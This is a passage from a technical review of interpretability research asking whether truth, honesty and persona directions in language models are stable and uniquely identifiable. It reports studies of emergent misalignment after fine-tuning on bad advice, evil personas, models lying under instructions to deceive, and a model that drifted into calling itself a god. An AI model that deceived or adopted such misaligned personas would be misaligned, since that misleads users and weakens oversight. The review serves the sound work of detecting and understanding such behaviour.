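Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. They fitted truth probes before and after training on bad medical advice, and the cosine similarities between the old and new probes were 0.35, 0.49 and 0.58 in three models. Refitting the probes might therefore have caused much of the apparent change in the models' judgements. To check, they scored false statements that deny historical atrocities with the old probe and scale. The scores rose by 0.48 to 0.53, compared with 0.16 to 0.41 for the new probes, so these statements had moved towards the true side of the original direction.

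Some of the larger increase could still come from a shift in the zero point, which would raise the scores of all statements. The comparison with the old probe didn't test this because it covered only claims about atrocities and the people responsible for them, with no neutral statements. With the new probes, the scores of false statements about neutral facts rose by at most 0.02 in two of the models and by about 0.1 in the third, so a general shift probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

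The angle between the two probes does not reliably show how much a model's judgements have changed. In Llama, character training turned the truth direction further than emergent misalignment did (cosine similarity of 0.40 versus 0.58) but changed the scores of false claims less.

### A preference direction that carries over

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction that keeps much of its meaning when the model changes character. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to calculate how strongly it preferred each task, and trained a probe to predict these preferences from the model's activations. They trained the probe only on data from the default assistant, then tested it while the model played other characters.

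One of these characters was evil, and its preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that predicted only what the assistant would like should therefore have done worse than chance on this character. Instead, the probe's predictions had a positive correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's preferences, though this accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Steering was much more effective. When the researchers pushed one task up along the direction and the other down, the average probability of choosing a task across six characters ranged from about 0.05 when it was pushed down to 0.95 when it was pushed up.

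With the default assistant, harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones. With the evil character, they scored 1.15 points higher. Whether the direction kept its meaning depends on how it is interpreted. It reversed if it represents harmlessness, but stayed the same if it represents what the current character prefers. The interpretation also matters for steering, because pushing along this direction made the evil character more evil.

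The probes transferred imperfectly, and each was somewhat biased towards the character it was trained on. This is compatible with the ICML study, because a direction extracted under one persona can still partly work under another, even if a new extraction under the second persona gives a different direction.

### Changes within a conversation

A direction can also give different results at different points in one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3 27B. When a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too. The researchers suspected that the probe tracked the expected answer instead of the correct one, so they added opposite-day examples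 to its training data.

The improved probe still failed on some questions. The researchers replayed two conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model talked about the power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. In both, the probe still separated correct from incorrect answers to general science questions, but it reversed the two on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to 0, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95 per cent.

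Psychologists call a similar pattern differential item functioning, where some questions relate to the trait differently in one group while the rest of the test works as before. The model had changed where it placed claims about one topic. The direction had not simply moved, because the probe still worked on the general questions. The model might now treat those claims as true, or the direction might track what the model's current role would assert.

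The second interpretation fits the evidence better. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The scores changed much less after a story clearly presented as science fiction. In the chakra conversation, the scores partly recovered after one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier answers. Training on the opposite-day examples made the probe robust to an explicit instruction to reverse answers, but not to a role that the model had gradually taken on.

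These findings have limits. The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, though those about chakras are less so. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and a smaller Gemma model with 4 billion parameters showed little change.

They also steered the model along a related direction, computed at the token before the answer, that normally pushed it towards saying yes. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say no. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was about the same as without any conversation. Later layers may have begun to use the direction differently after the chakra conversation, which is possible because a vector's effect depends on the rest of the activation. Training a new probe at the same token after that conversation would help show whether the direction had moved instead.

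### Representations under instructions to deceive

An explicit instruction to lie is a simpler case. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements true or false after a prompt that called for honest, neutral or dishonest answers. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B's labels matched the facts 97 per cent of the time under the honest prompt and 10 per cent under the dishonest one. Linear probes predicted the model's label well under all three prompts, but the researchers did not make the comparison that would show what happens to the truth direction.

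Long and colleagues infer that a single boundary works for all three prompts, and therefore that the model keeps its information about the facts. However, they trained a separate probe for each prompt, and those probes could point in different directions. Under the dishonest prompt, the model's label was usually the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the label also largely predicts the truth once its sign is reversed. Applying the honest prompt's probe to activations from the dishonest prompt would show whether the direction stayed the same, moved or reversed. Jayabahu's frozen probe kept working across 14 new instructions to deceive, which is better evidence that a truth direction can persist under such instructions.

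They also compared the average sparse-autoencoder features under different prompts. Features under the honest and neutral prompts were nearly the same, while those under the dishonest prompt differed sharply, especially around layers 10 to 16 of Llama. But these averages combine true and false statements. A prompt containing words like "dishonest" could shift the features of both by the same amount, which would change the intercept without bringing true and false statements closer together.

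### Do separately fine-tuned models agree?

The best evidence for stability comes from models that developed emergent misalignment after separate training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Training shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with an agreement of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind.

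Nadaf also looked for the relevant structure in the model before any of this training. The original model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, and the sets from four unrelated topics overlapped heavily. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

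So these directions had much the same effect before fine-tuning as during it. But removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions, or removal may be less effective at that stage. Removing them during training also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice, so the procedure may have prevented it from playing any bad character.

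The agreement may extend to the parts of the model that produce the behaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. They ranked the model's attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, by how much each head pushed activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three fine-tuned models. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 51 to 13 per cent in the finance model and from 42 to 11 per cent in the sports model. In the medical model, it reduced misaligned answers only from 39 to 23 per cent, and replacing random heads instead reduced them to 34 per cent.

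This test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three misalignment directions from the same set of answers, which the medical model had written, so some agreement was likely. In both studies, the three models began as copies of one model. The results therefore suggest that different kinds of bad advice draw on the same existing structure in that model, not that other models have the same structure.

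Another researcher found several directions, rather than one, across six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions that different people had trained on bad medical advice had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and the directions for finance and sports advice had a similarity of 0.75. But the medical direction had a similarity of −0.24 with the direction from a model trained to swear, and it also formed a separate group from finance and sports. That conflicts with Nadaf's result, in which the directions for all three kinds of advice agreed.

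The difference may come from the models or from the method. The researcher computed the Llama vectors by contrasting harmful with neutral prompts and chose the best layer separately for each model, so some cosine similarities may compare vectors from different layers. Steering also transferred between the groups. Vectors from the models trained on swearing and malicious answers were 57 to 64 per cent as effective in the advice models as in their original models, although vectors from the advice models were only 12 to 15 per cent as effective in the other group. The low cosine similarities therefore don't show that the types of misalignment are independent, because vectors at right angles can trigger the same behaviour.

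### Transfer between base models, chat models and families

Some directions, such as Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, transfer between base models and chat models. Zeng and colleagues report that when the standard method cannot extract a persona vector from a model, one from a related fine-tuned version of that model can work. But transfer isn't guaranteed, since probes trained on plain truths became worse at detecting sycophantic lies after post-training.

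A direction's effect can vary in strength with the format of the text, even within one kind of model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, an "evil" vector extracted from character descriptions in non-chat models raised the evil score by 11.2 points in new descriptions, 21.5 in dialogue and 6.7 in narration. The vector carried over to all three formats, but its effect was about three times as large in dialogue as in narration. The effect also varied widely from answer to answer, with a standard deviation of 31 points in dialogue.

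Models from different families have unrelated coordinates, and often different numbers of them, so researchers can't compare their vectors directly. They can instead measure the angles between vectors within each model and compare those angles across models, as Vicidomini did for truth directions. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) computes a vector for each Big Five trait from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. Researchers could run the same pairs through models from several families and compare the resulting angles. However, five traits give only ten angles, and similar wording in the sentences for two traits could bring their vectors closer in every model.

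Matching angles also don't show that a vector from one family would steer a model from another. To test that, researchers need a map between the two activation spaces, like the one Sadeghi and Becker fitted on neutral text. They could then check whether the transferred direction still separates the same cases, how strong its effect is, and whether its scores have the same zero point.

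## Which extra assumptions would single out one direction?

Singling out one steering direction takes an assumption that the data don't supply, just as splitting a receipt's total into two prices does. If the assumption is false, the result will still be a single direction, but the wrong one. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention independence, sparsity and invariance across environments as candidates, but they didn't test whether any of them works. Other researchers have proved what some of these assumptions would determine, but those proofs don't show whether a trait like honesty satisfies them.

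### Models that make the same predictions

The main assumption in one group of theorems is that two models predict text identically. Let f(x) be a model's last activation for the text x, after the final rescaling, and let g(y) be the row of the scoring matrix for token y. The model gives y a probability proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′ of the same dimension, gives every token the same probability as the first model does after every text. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder et al., 2020) shows that, under a condition called diversity, one model's activations must be a linear map of the other's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) writes out the map.

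The proof is short. Choose a reference token y₀ and let d(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). The logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities is then

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·d(y).

Both models have the same probabilities, so f(x)·d(y) = f′(x)·d′(y) for every text and token. If activations have M numbers, choose M tokens whose vectors d(y) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Make these vectors the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

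f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

A is the same for every text. If the activations also span all M dimensions, A has an inverse and d(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹d′(y). Diversity is the combination of these two requirements, one on the tokens and one on the activations. The token requirement is easy to meet because models usually have tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand numbers per activation.

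By the same algebra, a steering vector v added to a single frozen model just before the final scoring step is identifiable from the model's output probabilities. Adding v to f(x) changes the log ratio for token y by v·d(y). For the M chosen tokens, these changes make up the list Lᵀv, which determines v because L has an inverse. But researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where this argument doesn't apply because nonlinear layers come between the vector and the scores.

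A linear map can change the angle between two directions. Suppose one model's honesty direction is (1, 0) and its politeness direction is (0, 1). A second model replaces each activation (a, b) with (a + b, b) and each token vector (c, d) with (c, d − c). Every token's score stays the same, since (a + b)c + b(d − c) = ac + bd. In the second model, the honesty direction is still (1, 0), but the politeness direction is (1, 1), so their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether honesty and politeness overlap, even though their models predict the same text.

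Parallel vectors do stay parallel under such a map. For example, if the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest", the two differences will still be parallel after the map. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that several linear properties, including some forms of linear probing, hold in either all or none of the models that make the same predictions. Without diversity, this result requires an extra condition, because equivalent models can differ arbitrarily in the parts of an activation that never affect the scores. Vectors that are parallel in one model may then not be parallel in another.

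These results don't establish what a direction means. Marconato and colleagues point out that the difference between two meaningless strings could be parallel to the difference between two others. This would only require the log ratios of the two pairs' probabilities to be proportional in every context, even if nobody has a word for the pattern.

The theorem also holds only if the models' predictions match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close by the standard measure, KL divergence, while their activations remain far from any linear map of each other. The two models have the same most likely token but arrange the other tokens differently around it. As the token vectors get longer, both models become nearly certain of their first choice, so differences in the probabilities of the other tokens hardly affect the KL divergence. Nielsen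 and colleagues also found dissimilar activations in real image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar activations, so the problem may be less severe in large models.

### Concepts behind the text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, add an assumption about where text comes from. They suppose that a combination of discrete concepts, such as topic and sentiment, generates each text. They then show that, under several conditions,

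f(x) ≈ A × (log probabilities of the concept combinations, given x) + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. If two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, the difference between their activations lies along a direction that belongs to that concept. This would justify contrastive extraction for any concept that meets the conditions.

Honesty fits these conditions poorly. One condition is that the text nearly reveals which concepts produced it, but a successful lie reads like an honest statement. Another is that each token chosen for the proof hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts. But A is calculated from those changes, so making them smaller reduces both the error and the part of the formula that represents the concepts. Also, twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and their probabilities can't in general be recovered from a representation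 with only 4,096 dimensions.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory on 27 concepts, using pairs based on a collection of word analogies. They trained a linear classifier for each concept, and it lined up much more with the activation difference for its own concept than with the others. This is weak support, because each classifier learned from the same pairs that supplied the difference, and directions for unrelated concepts would be nearly perpendicular anyway. Liu and colleagues also stress that even people find it hard to write sentences that differ in only one concept. This is harder still for honesty, because turning an honest answer into a dishonest one usually changes its content too.

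### Choosing how to measure angles

Because ordinary angles between directions can differ between models with identical predictions, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed measuring angles with the causal inner product, which is meant to put concepts that can vary separately at right angles. For two final-layer steering vectors u and v, it is uᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counting equally. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses this inner product as an alternative to ordinary Euclidean geometry.

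Adding u changes the score of token y by u·g(y), so uᵀCv is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that u and v produce, and the corresponding cosine is their correlation. Two vectors point the same way in this geometry if they raise and lower the same tokens in the same proportions. At the last layer, this geometry weights directions by their effect on the output, as the earlier comparison of steering vectors suggested.

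Models that make the same predictions give the same causal inner product. If C is the identity matrix in the first of the two toy models, the honesty and politeness vectors have a causal inner product of 0. In the second model, the rows of C are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and the vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their causal inner product is also 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

Other measures also pass this test. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes whitening as a choice of geometry. Whitening transforms activations so that their own covariance matrix becomes the identity. In the first toy model, if the two numbers in the activations each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the honesty and politeness vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.5 after whitening but are at right angles under the causal inner product. Each result is the same in every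 equivalent model, so a researcher still has to decide whether tokens or activations should set the scale.

Fixing the angles between vectors also leaves the axes undetermined. According to *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026), whitening removes differences in scale and skew but not rotations. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that rotating whitened vectors leaves all their inner products unchanged. Factor analysis has the same rotation problem, and one solution there was to assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian.

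For honesty, the causal inner product can at most compare directions researchers already have. It compares them only by their effects on the next token, while honesty often depends on what a whole answer conveys or leaves out.

### Sparse changes between pairs of texts

Sparse Shift Autoencoders rely on the assumption that two texts usually differ in some concepts but not all. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, illustrate this with descriptions of two picture frames. Both are round, but one is pretty, pink and matte, and the other is ugly, grey and metallic. The method doesn't require labels for these three changes or pairs of texts that differ in only one concept.

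The method subtracts one text's activation from the other's and encodes the difference as a short list of numbers (the code), ideally one for each concept that varies in the data. A linear decoder then reconstructs the difference. The goal of training is to minimise the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero entries in the code. In practice, the researchers limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, which is easier to optimise.

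Suppose only honesty and politeness vary. In a third of the pairs only honesty changes, in another third only politeness changes, and in the rest both change by unrelated amounts. The table gives the number of nonzero entries with the true axes and with axes for the sum and difference of the two traits.

| What changes | Honesty and politeness axes | Sum and difference axes |
|---|---|---|
| Only honesty | 1 | 2 |
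| Only politeness | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2 |

Both codes reconstruct every difference perfectly, but the one that uses the true axes has fewer nonzero entries. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with the right limit on the average number of nonzero entries, the method recovers the true directions up to their order and length. They assume that activations depend linearly on the concepts, that the directions for the varying concepts are linearly independent, and that the changes cover every dimension of the concept space. Without the limit on nonzero entries, these assumptions determine the concepts only up to a linear map.

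The final assumption has two parts. First, for any concept, every other concept must change in at least some of the pairs where that one stays the same. If honesty and politeness always changed together, both sets of axes in the example would need two entries every time. Concepts can still be correlated, as long as each sometimes changes without the other.

Second, the amounts of change must vary continuously. Suppose every change in honesty or politeness is exactly one unit. The differences are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With (1, 1) and (0, 1) as axes, the first difference needs two entries and the others need one each, so the average is again 1.33. The method therefore could not single out honesty over "honesty and politeness together". This could be a problem for trait data if an instruction to be honest or dishonest always changes honesty by the same amount.

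Joshi and colleagues measure recovery by matching the learned entries to the labelled concepts and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. GemmaScope is a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the linear probe had access to the labels.

| Data | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
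| Two correlated concepts in single words | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is largest where two concepts are correlated, as expected from the theory. It is much smaller for the traits. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for only half of the variation in sycophancy, and the probe's perfect score shows that the activations contained the rest. The theorem applies to an ideal solution with unlimited data, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that the traits, the data or the training didn't meet the assumptions.

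The experiments didn't meet the assumption that researchers know how many concepts vary. Nobody knows this number for real text, so the researchers made the code as long as the activation. In a separate test, lengthening the code beyond the true number of concepts made steering more accurate but substantially lowered the recovery score. Better steering is therefore not a reliable sign of better recovery, although the two went together in most other comparisons.

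The recovered directions are also unlabeled. Joshi and colleagues suggest steering with each one to see how the text changes, but this evidence can't distinguish honesty from an honest-sounding style.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Ordinary sparse autoencoders, which encode single activations instead of differences, have no such guarantee. Researchers can test whether the solution is unique by retraining the same autoencoder from a different random starting point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each dictionary and 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

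On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features recurred in nearly every run and 10 per cent in almost none. With ten times as much training data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. Less than 1 per cent of features were unstable in an older type of autoencoder, but it reconstructed activations less accurately.

Other recent results on feature stability vary widely with the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56 per cent when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92 per cent of features had a match in a second run with a dictionary of 512 features, but only 55 per cent did with 32,768. The largest dictionary also had twice as many active features,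 so size may not explain the whole drop.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features lie in much the same subspaces from run to run, even though their individual directions differ, so they are not simply noise. To show how this could happen, they generated artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions within a plane describe the same data. If honesty lay in such a plane, different runs could find the same plane but different honesty directions.

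Unstable features also contributed less to reconstruction and prediction, and more often responded to spelling or punctuation, so a trait may be more likely to have a stable feature. But stability doesn't prove that a feature represents honesty, since every run could learn the same mixture of honesty and formal tone. A plausible explanation of a feature is even weaker evidence. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features, yet their features could still score highly when a language model wrote and tested explanations for them.

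### What the architecture forces

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of language models already supplies the missing constraint. Attention layers and the final scoring step read the residual stream vector h through linear maps. If a linear readout w·h gives the value of a property in every context, then the vectors for contexts with the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information this readout uses therefore lies along the same direction in every context.

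This argument is correct, but it assumes that a linear reading exists, which is much of what needs proving for honesty. It also does not determine a single reading if the model stores the same information in more than one place. Even a known w does not determine a steering vector, because w is a probe and any vector v with a positive w·v raises the reading.

To test the role of linear readouts, Saurez and colleagues trained a small model with a nonlinear final step to do division in modular arithmetic. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. The linear probe did succeed in some runs, where the model had spontaneously arranged the numbers in a circle. A nonlinear readout therefore allows representations that linear probes can't decode. Real models also have nonlinear feed-forward parts between their layers, which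 could compute whether an answer is honest from several separate readings.

Saurez and colleagues also propose a way to find directions without labels. They argue that the token "France" provides the direction for France, and that the same direction should appear in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They tested this in Llama 3 8B with countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. Depending on the category, names matched indirect descriptions of the same thing better than descriptions of other things in 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads.

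For honesty, this would probably find the wrong property. The token "honest" should give a direction for text about honesty, which can include the lies of a swindler who keeps saying "to be honest".

### Splitting a steering vector into parts

Researchers who already have a steering vector can try to separate what it mixes. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) start with two sets of answers, such as answers to medical questions and answers to general ones. They match each token's activation in the first set to the most similar activation in the second and take the difference. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, about 4 of them active at a time. A language model names each feature by comparing steered with unsteered answers, and a panel of language-model judges removes features that are irrelevant, badly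 described or redundant.

In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, four features remained for the medical data, covering cell signalling, medical treatment, disease, and references to research. Steering with the ordinary mean difference had produced a mixture of such topics. To measure how consistent the effects of steering were, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model describe what it had added to each of 128 answers, then averaged the similarity between the descriptions. In this case, the average was 0.21 for the mean difference and 0.33 for the four features.

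The features had more consistent effects on average in seven of eight combinations of data, model and layer. The exception was an unsafe-answers vector that was already specific to cyberattacks. Some of the improvement comes from the judges' selection, since applying it to randomly chosen activation differences also raised consistency.

However, a direction can have a consistent effect without being unique. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only to have found directions with distinguishable effects, not the true components. Applied to an honesty vector, the method might separate admitting ignorance from disagreeing with the user, and both from a blunt tone. That would help find unwanted parts to remove, but someone would still have to decide which remaining parts count as honesty.

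### Changing the environment

Comparing environments can help if the trait's direction stays fixed while its correlation with other traits changes. In Klein's simplified model, the mean difference is u + (2ρ − 1)v, where u is the trait's direction, v is the direction of a correlated trait, and ρ is the fraction of cases in which the two traits agree. If they agree in 90 per cent of cases in one environment and 60 per cent in another, the two mean differences are u + 0.8v and u + 0.2v. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6v, which reveals the correlated trait's direction without any labels for that trait.

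A researcher who knows both values of ρ can then calculate u. One who doesn't know them can still find a probe that is unaffected by the companion, because only one direction in the plane of u and v is perpendicular to v. Two environments can therefore be enough to determine a probe but not a steering vector. The method doesn't help with a companion that is equally common in both environments, just as decorrelating the data doesn't help with attributes nobody thought of. It also fails if u differs between the environments, which may happen when a model changes persona.

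Testing a vector in several environments doesn't by itself impose this assumption. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with their original and altered vectors on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres, and found mostly small differences between the two. On the familiar prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, well above their limit of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but if the differences were real, those prompts did distinguish the two vectors.

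Researchers can also intervene on the model's situation, for example by removing its motive to lie while keeping the question and the required tone the same. The resulting pairs of prompts would also suit a Sparse Shift Autoencoder, provided that other pairs changed the tone but not honesty. This approach seems more achievable than writing pairs that differ only in honesty.

### When the recovered variable has no name

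Even if every assumption held, the recovered variables might not include honesty. For example, the "evil" persona vector responded to both evil and dread. Its training data may have mixed two variables, or the model may have a single variable, something like "grim and cruel", for which English has no word. In that case, a researcher would be wrong to call the direction "evil" even if the method had recovered it perfectly.

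Honesty may also be a relation between variables. Suppose the first number in a toy activation is 1 if the model believes a statement and 0 if it believes the opposite, and the second is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Honest cases are then (1, 1) and (0, 0), and dishonest ones are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If all four are equally common, both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is zero and no linear probe can separate them. A method that perfectly recovered the underlying variables would find belief and assertion, neither of which is honesty. A real model might compute whether the two match in a later layer and represent the result along its own direction, as models seem to do for the truth of negated statements, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

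If the researcher in this example uses only statements that the model believes, the honest cases are all (1, 1), the dishonest ones are all (1, 0), and the mean difference is (0, 1). This direction would be perfectly stable and separate the two groups without error. Adding it would make the model assert things it believes, which would look like honesty in every test that used such statements. But it would also make the model assert things it believes are false.
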